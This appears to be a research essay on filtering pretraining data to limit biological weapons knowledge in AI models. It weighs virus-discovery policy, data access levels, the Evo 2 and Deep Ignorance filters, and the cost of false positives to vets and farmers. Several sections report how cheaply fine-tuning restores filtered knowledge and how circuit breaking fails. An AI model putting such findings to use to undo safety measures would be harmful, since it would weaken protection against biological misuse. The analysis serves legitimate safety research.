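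In 1997 the H5N1 strain of bird flu passed directly from birds to people in Hong Kong's live poultry markets, and the authorities stopped it by culling all the birds in the markets and on chicken farms, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026). H5N1 has since reached American dairy cattle, and by December 2025 health officials had confirmed 41 human cases linked to dairy herds. A vet's report on a sick herd describes a livestock disease, but officials also need such reports to tell whether the virus is getting better at infecting people.

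Knowing how a virus reaches people can also help stop it. In Bangladesh, people can catch Nipah virus from palm sap after infected bats have fed from the gourds that collect it. Field researchers designed bamboo screens to keep the bats out. A model trained on an article about the screens could help a health worker elsewhere, but a crude classifier might filter out the article because it describes how a dangerous virus infects people.

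### Surveillance, discovery and experiments

Writing about animal viruses covers several activities, and they carry different risks.

| Kind of text | Typical content | Main users | Main worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance and outbreak reports | Which known diseases are infecting which animals or people, and where | Vets, farmers, health agencies | Slight |
| Virus discovery | Previously unknown viruses in wildlife, and the animals that carry them | Disease ecologists, developers of diagnostic tests | May point to a virus that could cause a pandemic |
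| Experiments on host change | What allows a virus to infect a new host or spread in it | Virologists, some vaccine researchers | May help someone make a virus more dangerous |

Surveillance text is the easiest to keep in the training data. A notice that ducks on a farm have tested positive for bird flu helps neighbouring farms and is of very little use to an attacker.

Text about experiments on host change is the easiest to justify removing. Many of these experiments count as gain-of-function research of concern, which GAO defines as work that changes a microbe's traits in ways that could make it more harmful to people. GAO interviewed eight experts on this research, and seven said it had advanced scientific knowledge, though one of the seven thought the advances were only incremental. The eight split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines and treatments.

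GAO found broad agreement in the literature it reviewed that such work carries safety and security risks, and two sources warned specifically about publishing the results. No source identified an accident or outbreak that had definitely resulted from the work. However, one of the eight experts considered it proven "beyond a reasonable doubt" that this research had caused the COVID-19 pandemic.

The experts' disagreement about vaccines matters more for funding than for filtering. If the government stops paying for an experiment, as NIH did with many of these in June 2025, nobody may ever learn the result, whereas vaccine researchers can still read a published paper that a developer filters out of its training data.

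One paper can belong in two rows of the table, which makes the literature harder to sort than the table suggests. GAO describes a 2016 paper that identified bats as the main animal source of coronaviruses and drew on laboratory work to conclude that SARS-like viruses from animals could cause another outbreak. A health agency would use the first finding to decide where to look for viruses, while the second is closer to what critics worry about. A filter that handles whole documents has to keep both findings or remove both. Rathi and Radford's method of filtering individual words could in principle separate them, but they tested it on medicine, where the boundary is much easier to draw.

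### The case against looking for pandemic viruses

Scientists disagree most about whether to search for viruses that could cause pandemics. Kevin Esvelt, a biotechnologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued against it to a House subcommittee. In *Pandemic virus prediction and the proliferation of accessible weapons of mass destruction* (2021), he argued that any virus able to cause a pandemic is an accessible weapon of mass destruction, so a scientist who identifies one has in effect published a blueprint.

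The argument depends on the claim that attackers are held back by not knowing which virus to choose. As far as Esvelt knows, nobody has a credible pandemic weapon, but thousands of people have enough training to exploit one if scientists identified it. He thinks perhaps a few hundred of nature's millions of viruses have pandemic potential, so an attacker who guessed would almost certainly fail.

Esvelt doubts that small groups could do the search themselves, since leading scientists had spent well over $100 million on it without finding a truly credible threat. Powerful states could do it but have little reason to, because a pandemic would kill their own people too. So if the United States and its allies stopped, others probably wouldn't take over, at least for some years. The argument is much weaker if this prediction about other governments is wrong.

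Esvelt also thinks the benefits are small. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in less than two days, so knowing the virus in advance would have saved almost no design time. Scientists are unlikely to find the right virus among so many, and the search takes money from early-warning systems.

To test whether the trade is worthwhile, Esvelt supposes that virus prediction causes no accidents and prevents every natural pandemic. The question is whether that would justify giving thousands of people the power to start pandemics deliberately. A rough calculation shows what the answer depends on. Five pandemics between 1889 and 2019 each killed more than a million people, or about one every 26 years. If 5,000 people could start one, perfect prediction would break even only if each of them had less than a 1 in 130,000 chance of doing so in a given year:

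1 ÷ (26 × 5,000) = 1 ÷ 130,000

If prediction prevented only a tenth of natural pandemics, the limit would be 1 in 1.3 million. Nobody can measure probabilities that small, so people's views on virus discovery will depend on their views of human nature. The calculation also assumes that a deliberate pandemic would be no worse than a natural one, but Esvelt thinks it could be much worse.

Esvelt objects only to a set of laboratory experiments that test whether a particular virus could cause a pandemic. He estimates that they make up well under 1 percent of virology. He supports monitoring the places where people and animals meet, and research on how to prevent spillover. A filter based on this argument would keep wildlife surveys and outbreak reports but remove evidence that identifies a virus as a likely pandemic agent.

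### The case for virus discovery

Defenders reply that fast vaccines depend on earlier research. Experts told GAO that field research during the SARS outbreak of 2002–2003 helped scientists understand coronavirus spike proteins and later develop COVID-19 vaccines quickly. On this view, Moderna needed only two days to design its vaccine because others had spent years studying related viruses. Officials at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention added that field work helps develop diagnostic tests.

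Discovery can also guide surveillance. PREDICT, a US programme that searched for animal viruses, found that bats, rodents and shrews were more likely than other mammals to shed coronaviruses. Its staff then worked with local officials to change how people behaved around bats. In July 2026, the vaccine alliance Gavi published an article, *New virus catalogue reveals which pathogens pose the greatest threat*, arguing that a catalogue of the riskiest viruses could help scientists spot the next pandemic early. Esvelt thinks a well-supported catalogue of that kind would also show attackers which viruses are the riskiest, which is the one thing they don't know.

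There is little evidence that discovering viruses prevents pandemics, and there may never be much. Participants in GAO's expert meeting said that virus field research has not been shown to prevent any pandemic, and that this cannot be shown because nobody can observe what would have happened without the research. One expert said it had never predicted which virus would spill over. Some researchers would prioritize testing people for infections, which reveals the viruses that have already crossed into humans.

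Several of the best examples also come from viruses that were already known. SARS had infected thousands of people before it led scientists to study spike proteins, and Nipah was making people ill before anyone built a bamboo screen. These cases are good reasons to study a virus after it has reached people, but weaker reasons to collect unknown ones.

A search for new animal viruses is unlikely to find an important one, which is a problem for both attackers and vaccine companies. If 300 of a million animal viruses could cause a pandemic, a random sample of 958, the number of new viruses PREDICT found, would contain about 0.3 of them on average. PREDICT's researchers looked in likely places, so the expected number was probably higher. Still, a newly discovered virus is usually of little use to either group until further experiments show what it can do.

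A developer could keep text about virus families, hosts and places, and remove detailed evidence about the pandemic potential of individual viruses. Much of the benefit that defenders describe comes from knowing which families and animals to watch, and PREDICT's second phase concentrated on four families. That knowledge helps health agencies prepare without identifying a particular virus as a weapon. But health agencies might also want some of the evidence this filter would remove.

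### What happened to the American programmes

The US government has largely sided with the critics, though its stated reasons have varied.

| Programme | Funder | Budget | Work | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREDICT | US Agency for International Development (USAID) | $208 million | Identified 1,173 viruses, 958 of them new | Ran from 2009 to 2020 |
| DEEP VZN | USAID | $125 million | Planned to collect more than 800,000 samples | Launched in October 2021; USAID decided to end it in 2023 |
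| CREID | National Institutes of Health (NIH) | $82 million, projected | Ten centres studying pathogens that could jump from animals to people | Launched in 2020; NIH ended it in June 2025 |

In December 2021, two months after DEEP VZN launched, two White House biosecurity officials privately advised the head of USAID to close it, according to BMJ Group, which publishes the medical journal that broke the story. Critics feared that a researcher might catch a virus or that a laboratory might release one. According to a May 2023 letter published by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2023), USAID had added stricter safeguards but still lacked enough control over the organisations doing the work.

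*Biden administration quashes virus research after critics raise safety concerns* (Donovan Smith, 2023) reported that USAID began winding the programme down in July 2023 with Washington State University, which led it. USAID told BMJ Group's journal that the decision reflected "the relative risks and impact of our programming". It told GAO, more narrowly, that studying new viruses before they infect people did not fit its current health priorities. Neither explanation shows whether the agency accepted the argument about weapons, and most of the public criticism concerned accidents.

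Removing papers from a model's training data does not stop a field worker from catching a virus from a bat. DEEP VZN's closure may have had little to do with what discovery papers contained, so it may not be a good reason for a developer to filter them.

The end of CREID is even harder to interpret. In its stop-work order to one centre, NIH called the research "unsafe for Americans and not a good use of taxpayer funding" but did not explain the danger, according to SafetyNews, a New Zealand publication on workplace safety. One of the closed projects was designed to detect emerging viruses where people live close to forests connected to the Congo and Amazon basins. It combined surveillance of people, animals and disease-carrying insects, according to GHTC (2026), a coalition that lobbies for global health research. The project looks a lot like the monitoring Esvelt wanted to protect.

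NIH's infectious disease institute has since moved further from the subject. In January 2026 the NIH director said the institute would focus more on diseases that now affect Americans than on predicting future ones, according to Scientific American's *Key NIH research institute told to remove references to 'pandemic preparedness'*. Researchers elsewhere are still looking for animal viruses. NPR's *Frozen bits of bats could harbor hints about the next spillover virus* (2026) describes a Cambridge ecologist who is searching for them in museum collections, partly because sampling wild animals is so expensive that scientists have surveyed few species.

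Closing a virus discovery programme prevents new findings but leaves published ones available. A pretraining filter keeps published findings out of one model and does not affect research. A government could therefore reasonably stop funding virus discovery while developers leave the existing literature in their training data.

### The five Biosecurity Data Levels

The most detailed attempt to sort this material into categories is the set of Biosecurity Data Levels that Bloomfield and colleagues proposed in February 2026. The levels cover data that could train specialised biological models, and each has its own access rules.

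| Level | Data covered | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | Open, with optional monitoring |
| 1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with records of use |
| 2 | For virus families that could cause pandemics in animals: crossover to people, host range, survival in the environment, susceptibility of host populations and evasion of detection | Only for users with an accredited identity |
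| 3 | For virus families likely to infect people: transmissibility, severity of disease, and resistance to immunity or medical treatment | Approval for each use, in a secure computing environment |
| 4 | For virus families likely to cause human pandemics: variants that spread better, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than known natural forms | Screening in advance, in a secure computing environment |

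The scheme sorts data by what it covers about a virus, not by whether the virus infects animals or people. A bird flu dataset could fall under level 2 if it concerns which animals the virus infects, level 3 if it concerns how the virus spreads among people, or level 4 if it concerns a variant that spreads better than any found in nature. This is more workable than sorting by host, because influenza viruses infect both birds and people.

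Bloomfield and colleagues include pandemic-like events in animals and plants among the harms that AI could enable, but their levels cover these much less than human pandemics. Plant viruses appear only in level 1, as viruses that infect eukaryotes. Toxins, bacterial and fungal crop diseases, and bacteria that infect people, such as anthrax, have no level of their own, so they fall into level 0, which is open. A developer who copied the levels into a text filter would get something close to the pandemic view, with some livestock viruses added.

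The levels apply only to newly created data. Bloomfield and colleagues would have scientists classify a dataset before collecting it, and a committee would then review the decision. Web text is already public, and developers cannot consult the people who wrote its hundreds of millions of documents. The proposal also leaves most biological data open, because the researchers want to protect only a narrow band that materially increases the potential for misuse, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026).

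The boundaries need more work even for datasets. Bloomfield and colleagues consider older research policies too vague because they rely on what scientists "reasonably anticipated" an experiment would do, but their own levels 1 to 4 all cover data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model certain things. They describe the levels as preliminary and want an independent board to write objective rules specifying which virus families and how much data each level covers. A classifier for web text would need similarly detailed rules and would have to apply them to documents much messier than a dataset.

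### Lifting restrictions during an outbreak

Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen that is causing a significant, continuing outbreak, because sharing data quickly can save lives. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia author who admires the scheme, asks how this exemption would have worked in practice.

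Scientists shared the first genome of the COVID-19 virus on January 10, 2020. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus entered human cells, and vaccine companies were using the results before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of that data would probably have belonged in level 3 or 4. Researchers would have needed the exception before the scale of the threat was clear, and perhaps before the expert panel that grants it had met.

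H5N1 would pose the opposite difficulty. It has been spreading among American cattle since 2024, so the exception might already apply. Applying it would open up data on one of the animal viruses that health officials are watching most closely for signs of a pandemic. This would help vets and vaccine researchers, but it might also help the people the restrictions were meant to stop.

A pretraining filter can't have an exception of this kind. If a developer trains a model without text on a group of animal viruses, it can't restore that knowledge on the day one of them starts to infect people. The developer could train the model further on the removed papers, but that takes time. It could also let the model look up new reports, but the model might misread them without the background. This is a reason to keep ordinary veterinary and outbreak literature in the training data, even for viruses that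 worry a developer.

### What the exclusions did to Evo 2 and ESM3

Developers of biological sequence models have avoided having to separate animal viruses from human ones by excluding both. Evo 2's training data excludes the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals or plants, and the training data for the open version of ESM3, a protein model, excludes viral proteins.

The exclusions made ESM3 noticeably worse on virus-related tests and left Evo 2 poor at predicting how changes to a human virus would affect its ability to reproduce, according to Bloomfield and colleagues, who do not give figures. Some of the same researchers later found that Evo 2 improved at such tasks after further training on data its developers had excluded. This supports the idea that the data matter, but it also shows that others can train the model on them later.

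A team from Scale AI, several universities and two safety organisations built BioRiskEval, a set of tests to measure how well such exclusions last. The tests cover how well a model predicts viral genomes, the effects of mutations, and the severity of disease. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Boyi Wei, Siegel and Henderson, summarises the results. (Boyi Wei is a different person from Jerry Wei of Anthropic.)

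The team easily restored much of the ability to predict viral genomes that Evo 2 lacked because of its exclusion of viral data, and what the model learned about some viruses carried over to their relatives. The team also found that, even before further training, Evo 2 had kept some information relevant to predicting the effects of mutations. If training on one virus teaches a model about its relatives, removing only the human viruses would probably achieve little in a model of this kind, which is an argument for a broad exclusion like Evo 2's. But the team's results also suggest that even a broad exclusion is easy to undo when anyone can download the model.

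The finding about retained information gives limited cause for alarm. Wei and colleagues report that Evo 2's predictions about mutations had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real effects, which means they accounted for roughly 4 percent of the variation. The unfiltered model that Evo 2 matched was a different and much smaller one, so the comparison doesn't show how well Evo 2 would have done without the exclusion. The team had data on disease severity only for influenza A. They consider the model too unreliable for anyone to weaponise easily today.

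### What does not carry over to language models

These results do not show that text filters fail. Wei and colleagues contrast their results with those from language models, where filtering has shown some promise, and O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered language models resisted a good deal of hostile retraining. The difference may arise because related viruses have similar genomes, so a sequence model can infer much about one from another. Text about two related viruses may share a vocabulary without revealing the same facts. But no experiment has directly compared the two kinds of model on this point, and a large language model may also infer a lot about one virus from text on its relatives.

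The exclusions are also much easier to apply to sequences than to text. Genome databases generally record which organism each sequence comes from, so a developer can remove a whole branch of viruses by its label. An article about a bird flu outbreak has no such label, and it may discuss dead chickens, a sick farm worker and the price of eggs together. Adding the names of animal viruses to a blocklist would catch the article whether or not it contained anything dangerous.

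Sequence models and chatbots also create different risks. Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who helped write the data levels, told Axios that the concern behind them is that a specialised model, rather than an off-the-shelf version of ChatGPT or Claude, might learn how a virus's genes affect its behaviour and help someone design a more dangerous one. A chatbot is more likely to help by explaining published work or giving advice, so the data that matter most for a sequence model may matter little for a chatbot.

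Excluding viruses from Evo 2's training data mainly affects scientists who work with genomes, and many of them can use another tool. A similar exclusion from a general chatbot's training data would affect poultry farmers, rural vets and people who find a dead bird in the garden.

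## What current filters already remove and what wider ones would cost

Current filters may already be unintentionally removing knowledge that farmers and vets use. The filter that O'Brien and colleagues built for *Deep Ignorance* targets the knowledge tested by WMDP-Bio, which mostly concerns agents that spread among people. It also removes text on poultry and pig diseases, and a great deal that has nothing to do with disease. The paper gives enough figures to estimate how much it removes, and so to guess roughly how much useful text a wider filter would remove.

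### From 15,231 papers to 6,178 terms

The team built the blocklist from 15,231 of the papers that WMDP-Bio marks for removal and set others aside for tuning and testing. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model, read each paper and listed scientific terms that rarely appear in general text. The team told it to skip words that the COVID-19 pandemic had made common, such as "lockdown". The model then reviewed the terms and kept those it judged relevant to biological risk on their own.

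A further check compared the terms with ordinary biology. The team kept a term only if the papers marked for removal accounted for at least 40 percent of its occurrences. A term that occurred in 40 of those papers and 60 general ones would just qualify, although most of the papers using it are harmless. The rule is stricter than it sounds, because the team had nearly four times as many general papers. If it counted across the papers it used for training, a term at the limit is about 2.6 times as common in the papers marked for removal:

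(40 ÷ 15,231) ÷ (60 ÷ 59,041) ≈ 2.6

The team chose 40 percent by trying several values on papers it had set aside, and ended up with 6,178 terms.

The filter keeps any document with fewer than two of these terms, which covers about 92 percent of web documents. The simplest version of the filter removes all the rest. Other versions send them to the classifier, which scores a long document in pieces. If any piece scores above the threshold, the classifier rejects the whole document, so a single alarming paragraph can cause an entire veterinary manual to be removed.

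The classifier was trained on 198,184 documents. These included the WMDP-Bio papers, rewritten versions of those papers, and web pages that Llama had labelled. They also included texts on computer security, economics, physics, chemistry and law as examples of what to keep. The chemistry texts could affect how the classifier handles writing about toxins, because they train it to treat chemical writing as usually harmless.

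Building and running the filter, with both tools used throughout, added only 0.83 percent to the computation needed to train the model.

### What each version removed

The team trained its models in two stages. The main stage used about 410 million web documents. The final stage, called annealing, was a tenth as long and used better text with much more science. EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, a page that accompanies the released models, gives test scores for each version of the filter, including a mild one that removed only documents the classifier scored above 0.5.

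| Version | Removed, main stage | Removed, final stage | WMDP-Bio, options shown | WMDP-Bio, options hidden | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Blocklist, then classifier at 0.5 | 0.94% | 2.02% | 38.0% | 29.4% | 44.1% |
| Blocklist; classifier added in final stage only | 8.42% | 4.96% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Blocklist only | 8.42% | 9.36% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |

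Guessing would score about 25 percent on all three tests. The team used two forms of WMDP-Bio because always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on the original. For one form, it dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly without being given the question. For the other, it left the answer options out of the prompt and checked which option the model rated most likely. On this second form, the blocklist alone brought the score down to chance.

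Averaged over both forms of the test, the mild version lowered the score by 6.0 points, compared with 9.8 for the blocklist alone. It achieved about 60 percent of the reduction while removing about a ninth as many documents in the main stage. Each row describes a single trained model, so small differences between rows may be chance, but removing the first 1 percent of documents clearly lowered the score much more than removing the next 7 percent.

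A developer has to choose how strict a filter is as well as which subjects it covers. A mild filter covering several subjects could remove fewer documents than a strict filter covering only pandemic viruses. But nobody has trained a model with a mild filter of that kind, so we don't know how much the model would still know about each subject.

### How many of the removed documents were off target

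Recall is the share of unwanted documents that a filter catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. On test documents from the WMDP collections, the blocklist had a recall of 98 percent and a precision of 58 percent. Precision fell to 44 percent when the team added web pages to the test.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) cites the 44 percent figure as an example of how imprecise filters that use little compute are. But the blocklist would probably be even less precise on web data. About 36 percent of the documents in that test were unwanted, a far higher share than on the web, and a filter's measured precision tends to rise with that share.

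A better estimate comes from the labels the team used to train the classifier, which Llama assigned to web documents the blocklist had already flagged. Adding up the published counts, Llama labeled 8,538 of 74,865 documents, or 11 percent, as unwanted. The team had instructed it to count borderline documents as unwanted and to lean the same way on technical text about COVID-19, so stricter criteria might have produced a lower share.

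At that rate, roughly 3.9 million of the about 34.5 million documents the blocklist removed from the main stage were on target, and 30.6 million were not. The mild filter removed 0.94 percent of documents and the blocklist removed 8.42 percent, which also suggests that about 11 percent of the blocklist's removals were on target. The two estimates aren't independent, because the classifier was trained partly on Llama's labels. No human expert checked a large sample, and O'Brien and colleagues say only that their filters probably have high false-positive rates.

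Adding the classifier in the final stage rescued about 47 percent of the documents that the blocklist had flagged there. Many of those it still removed were plainly harmless. The paper prints a few, picked at random:

- a news story about oil prices that mentioned a new COVID-19 variant
- an encyclopedia article on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short
- a programmer's question about protecting software from copying
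- a set of French translation exercises, one of them about monitoring drought

Others were medical, such as a review of what causes Crohn's disease and an article on combining antibiotics. The team suspects that the classifier mislabeled translation exercises because it was trained only on English.

Despite all this, the models did about as well as before on general tests. In their post on the project, O'Brien and colleagues write that the result moved them towards thinking that "underfiltering is a more common concern than overfiltering". That is a reasonable reading of their benchmarks, but the losses were spread thinly over a huge range of subjects. A model can learn about oil prices from thousands of other stories, whereas it may have far fewer documents about an uncommon disease of turkeys.

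### How long the ignorance lasts

To test whether an attacker could restore the filtered knowledge, the team fine-tuned its models on the WMDP-Bio papers for 10,000 steps. This took about 305 million tokens (words or parts of words), or two passes through the collection. The filtered models learned some of the material but still scored below the unfiltered one. Models protected by circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its own processing of hazardous text, reached the unfiltered model's score after far less fine-tuning. Circuit breaking failed even when the team fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia text, which taught the filtered models none of the WMDP-Bio material.

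In the earlier studies the team lists, the longest such attack ran for 3,000 steps, and most were much shorter. But 10,000 steps is still cheap. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* puts the cost of reversing the safeguard at less than $100 for someone who already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues agree that the need for computing power wouldn't stop an attacker for long, but suggest that the need to collect good text might. Collecting text would presumably be less of an obstacle for livestock disease, because so much of the literature on it is openly available.

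A later paper, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), questions whether missing information alone explains why these models were slow to relearn. In another later paper, Glarou and Jaggi found that a developer can make relearning harder by actively suppressing a subject during pretraining as well as filtering it. With both methods, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone to bring a billion-parameter model's predictions up to the level of an unfiltered model. Neither paper measured how long a model would stay ignorant of toxins or of crop and livestock pathogens.

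### Animal diseases and toxins on the blocklist

The *Deep Ignorance* paper prints a random sample of 100 blocklist terms. Two name poultry viruses, including "newcastle disease virus", and a third is the formal name of a pig virus. The team didn't set out to cover farm animals, but WMDP's virology papers evidently discuss them.

Three terms in 100 would mean about 185 on the full list, but because the sample is small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 530. Even so, the blocklist almost certainly contains dozens of terms for farm animal viruses. A developer who adopted it to stop human pandemics would unintentionally filter some veterinary text.

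The sample names no toxin. It would be easy to conclude that the blocklist ignores toxins, but the sample is too small to show that. When something fails to appear in *n* random draws, a rule of thumb called the rule of three puts the highest plausible rate at about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95 percent confidence. Here that is

3 ÷ 100 = 3 percent, and 3 percent of 6,178 ≈ 185 terms

So the full list could contain as many as 185 toxin names, enough to cover every toxin on the US and Australia Group lists several times over. If it contained exactly 22, one for each toxin entry on the Australia Group's list, a random sample of 100 terms would miss all of them about 70 percent of the time. The sample therefore rules out very little except a blocklist that is largely about toxins.

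Coverage of crop diseases is harder to judge. The sample includes a broad class of viruses, some of which infect plants, and "sedentary endoparasites", a term plant scientists use for worms that live in roots. Neither suggests that the coverage is systematic.

Many of the 100 terms on the blocklist are not specific to any disease. More than a dozen are general laboratory tools or methods, such as "taq dna polymerase", "in situ hybridisation" and "bioinformatics", which biologists use to study cancer, wheat and fruit flies as well as viruses. Any two are enough to flag a paper, so the blocklist must catch a good deal of plant science, veterinary research and toxicology that doesn't name any agent listed as dangerous. For example, it could remove a paper on a shellfish poison because of how the laboratory copied its DNA samples.

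This kind of coverage is erratic because it depends on how technical a document is and hardly at all on whether the document could help an attacker. A developer shouldn't count it as protection against toxins or agricultural threats, although it does disadvantage the people who study them.

### A poultry leaflet and a crop bulletin

Two invented documents show how the two-term rule treats text written for farmers. The first is a leaflet from a poultry vaccine supplier:

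"Give the inactivated vaccine to young hens before they start to lay. It protects them against Newcastle disease virus. Keep the bottles in a refrigerator, and call your vet if birds cough or stop eating."

The leaflet contains two terms from the published sample, "inactivated vaccine" and "newcastle disease virus", so the blocklist-only filter would remove it. With the classifier added, removal would depend on the leaflet's score, and the very low threshold would make removal more likely. If the supplier had used the synonym "killed vaccine", the leaflet would have matched only one term in the sample.

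The second is a bulletin from a county farm adviser:

"Rust has appeared on winter wheat in the south of the county. Some varieties resist only certain biotypes of the fungus, so check the seed label before you sow."

"Biotypes" is the only term in the bulletin that is also in the sample, so on that evidence the bulletin stays in the training data. The other 6,078 terms on the full list could change the result. It could also change if the adviser added that the university had used bioinformatics to identify the strain, because "bioinformatics" would be a second term.

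Neither document would help anyone attack a farm. The filter treats them differently because the papers it was trained on contain more terms about animal vaccines than about wheat. Adding the names of crop diseases to the list would make the filter as likely to remove the bulletin as the leaflet.

### The price of a wider filter

Precision largely determines what a wider filter would cost. Suppose a developer wants to remove 100,000 documents about deliberately harming crops or livestock from a collection of 410 million. The 100,000 is invented. If the filter catches 98 percent of them, it removes 98,000 unwanted documents, and the number of other documents it removes is

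98,000 × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

| Precision | Unwanted documents removed | Other documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98,000 | 10,900 |
| 58% | 98,000 | 71,000 |
| 44% | 98,000 | 124,700 |
| 11% | 98,000 | 792,900 |

The last row uses the precision estimated above for the existing blocklist on web text. At that precision, a filter would remove about eight harmless documents for every unwanted one. It could still be wrong about only a very small share of the collection, since 792,900 documents are about 0.2 percent of it.

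A filter's precision, the share of flagged documents that are actually unwanted, falls as unwanted documents become rarer. A filter that catches 98 percent of unwanted documents and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest is about 50 percent precise if one document in 100 is unwanted, but only 9 percent precise if one in 1,000 is. Text about attacking farms is presumably much rarer than text about human viruses, so a developer who widens a filter to cover it should expect lower precision, even from an equally good classifier.

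The harm also depends on which documents the filter removes by mistake. Suppose the collection has a million useful documents on animal and plant health. If a tenth of the mistakes in the last row were among them, a model would lose about 8 percent of that literature, which might barely affect its performance. If all the mistakes were, it would lose 79 percent. The existing filter's mistakes include news stories and programming questions. A filter trained to recognise livestock disease would probably concentrate its mistakes on veterinary text, where they would do the most harm.

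Little research has compared narrow and wide filters directly. Shilov and colleagues trained small models on Wikipedia, using a narrow filter that removed biology articles and a wide one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They then measured how much biology text each model needed to learn what it had missed. The model with the narrow filter needed 85 million tokens and the one with the wide filter needed 92 million, about 8 percent more. This small difference suggests that a developer worried only about pandemic viruses has little reason to remove veterinary and plant science just to make the filtered knowledge harder to relearn, but it doesn't weaken the case for removing text that is dangerous in itself.

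Results from protein models are more encouraging for wide filters. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* describes models trained without proteins from viruses that infect people, with the exclusion then widened in steps to cover all viruses and similar proteins from other organisms. Even the widest exclusions left the models' ability to predict non-viral proteins essentially unchanged. This may not hold for text filters, because a model can learn about most other proteins without viral ones, but text on animal disease overlaps a good deal with text on food, trade and farming.

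A company that runs its own model could restore some of the lost knowledge by giving the model documents to read. In a test of 1,000 questions written from the abstracts of WMDP-Bio papers, the filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one when they could read the relevant abstract. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could connect its model to a database of sensitive papers for trusted users only. A veterinary service could do the same with disease manuals if the model still knew enough background to use them, but this wouldn't help a farmer who asks a general chatbot about a sick cow.

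### Removing passages instead of documents

Much of the waste comes from discarding whole documents over a few sentences. Rathi and Radford tried to avoid this by filtering individual tokens. Their classifier scores each token in context, because a word like "virus" may refer to medicine or computer security. In one version, the model still reads the unwanted tokens but doesn't learn to predict them, and in the other, a blank marker replaces them.

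In tests on removing medical knowledge, token filtering did less damage to biology, the neighbouring subject meant to be kept, than document filtering that reduced medical knowledge by the same amount. In the largest models tested, with 1.8 billion parameters, replacing the filtered tokens with blank markers made the model as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Document filtering was equivalent to training with about one thirtieth of the computing power.

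Both methods brought scores on two medical exams down to around chance. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and had no effect on other sciences. An attacker using fine-tuning to restore the medical knowledge needed 13 times as much text after token filtering as after unlearning, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering.

Token filtering, which removes passages rather than whole documents, would solve part of the problem for agriculture. A long report on egg prices could lose a technical paragraph about a virus and keep the rest. The poultry leaflet would lose more of its value, because the filter might remove the passages that tell the farmer which disease the vaccine prevents. If vets need the sensitive material itself, the developer still has to decide which passages of it are dangerous.

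Labels might be fairly easy to obtain, because classifiers trained on labels for whole documents or sentences were only slightly worse at picking out individual tokens than those trained on labels for each token. Plant pathologists could therefore label whole bulletins as harmful or harmless, rather than each word. They would still need to be accurate, since even a small rise in the rate of wrong labels made filtering noticeably less effective.

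Rathi and Radford also found that filtered models could distinguish medical text from other text but were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. They conclude that filtering doesn't allow fine control over several removed subjects. A developer who removed text on both pandemic viruses and cattle diseases might later find it hard to train the model to refuse questions about the viruses while attempting those about the cattle diseases.

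Shilov and colleagues use another method that tolerates missing labels better. Like Anthropic's modular pretraining, it confines the unwanted subject to a reserved part of the model that the developer can delete after training. Text without a clear label can change any part of the model. They tested the method on a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. Ordinary filtering quickly lost its effect when even a few Spanish stories were left unlabelled. With their method, much of what the model learned from such stories was stored in the reserved part, so deleting that part still removed most of the Spanish.

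This approach could suit subjects for which experts have labelled few documents, such as toxins and crop disease. However, training on Wikipedia needed about 6 percent more computing power to reach the same general knowledge. The models were also tiny, with at most 254 million parameters, and separating two languages is far easier than separating useful veterinary science from dangerous veterinary science.

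### Knowledge that the tests left out

O'Brien and colleagues checked for damage with several standard tests. The main one, MMLU, covers 57 subjects, from law to mathematics. They looked separately at its high-school and college biology questions to see whether the models had kept harmless knowledge close to the filtered material. They excluded virology and medical genetics from that comparison because those subjects overlap too much with WMDP-Bio. The other tests cover everyday physical reasoning, choosing a sensible continuation of a story, and predicting the last word of a passage.

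None of these tests measures veterinary medicine, plant pathology or food safety. A model could lose the ability to tell one cattle disease from another and still answer school-level questions about how cells divide. The finding that filtering did no noticeable harm therefore covers only general knowledge and basic biology, and provides very little evidence that a filtered model would still be useful to a vet.

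The general scores also vary too much to reveal a small loss. On the test of predicting a passage's last word, one filtered model scored seven points higher than the unfiltered one. Removing virology papers is unlikely to have improved performance on this test, so much of that difference is probably noise or a side effect of the documents that replaced the removed ones. A loss of one or two points in some area of agriculture would not be noticeable in an average that varies this much.

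O'Brien and colleagues didn't measure the benefit of filtering these subjects either, because they didn't test what their models knew about toxins or about attacks on crops and livestock. Their filter covered these subjects erratically, through shared laboratory vocabulary, which might have lowered that knowledge a lot or hardly at all. Other teams could find out, because the filtered and unfiltered models are public, along with the original training data.

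Outsiders can't check what most commercial filters remove. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that the leading developers who mentioned filtering gave no precise details. The team thinks companies keep quiet about pretraining to protect trade secrets and avoid copyright lawsuits. A company may already be removing text on toxins or foot-and-mouth disease, deliberately or by accident, and the farmers and poison centres that use its model would have no way to know.
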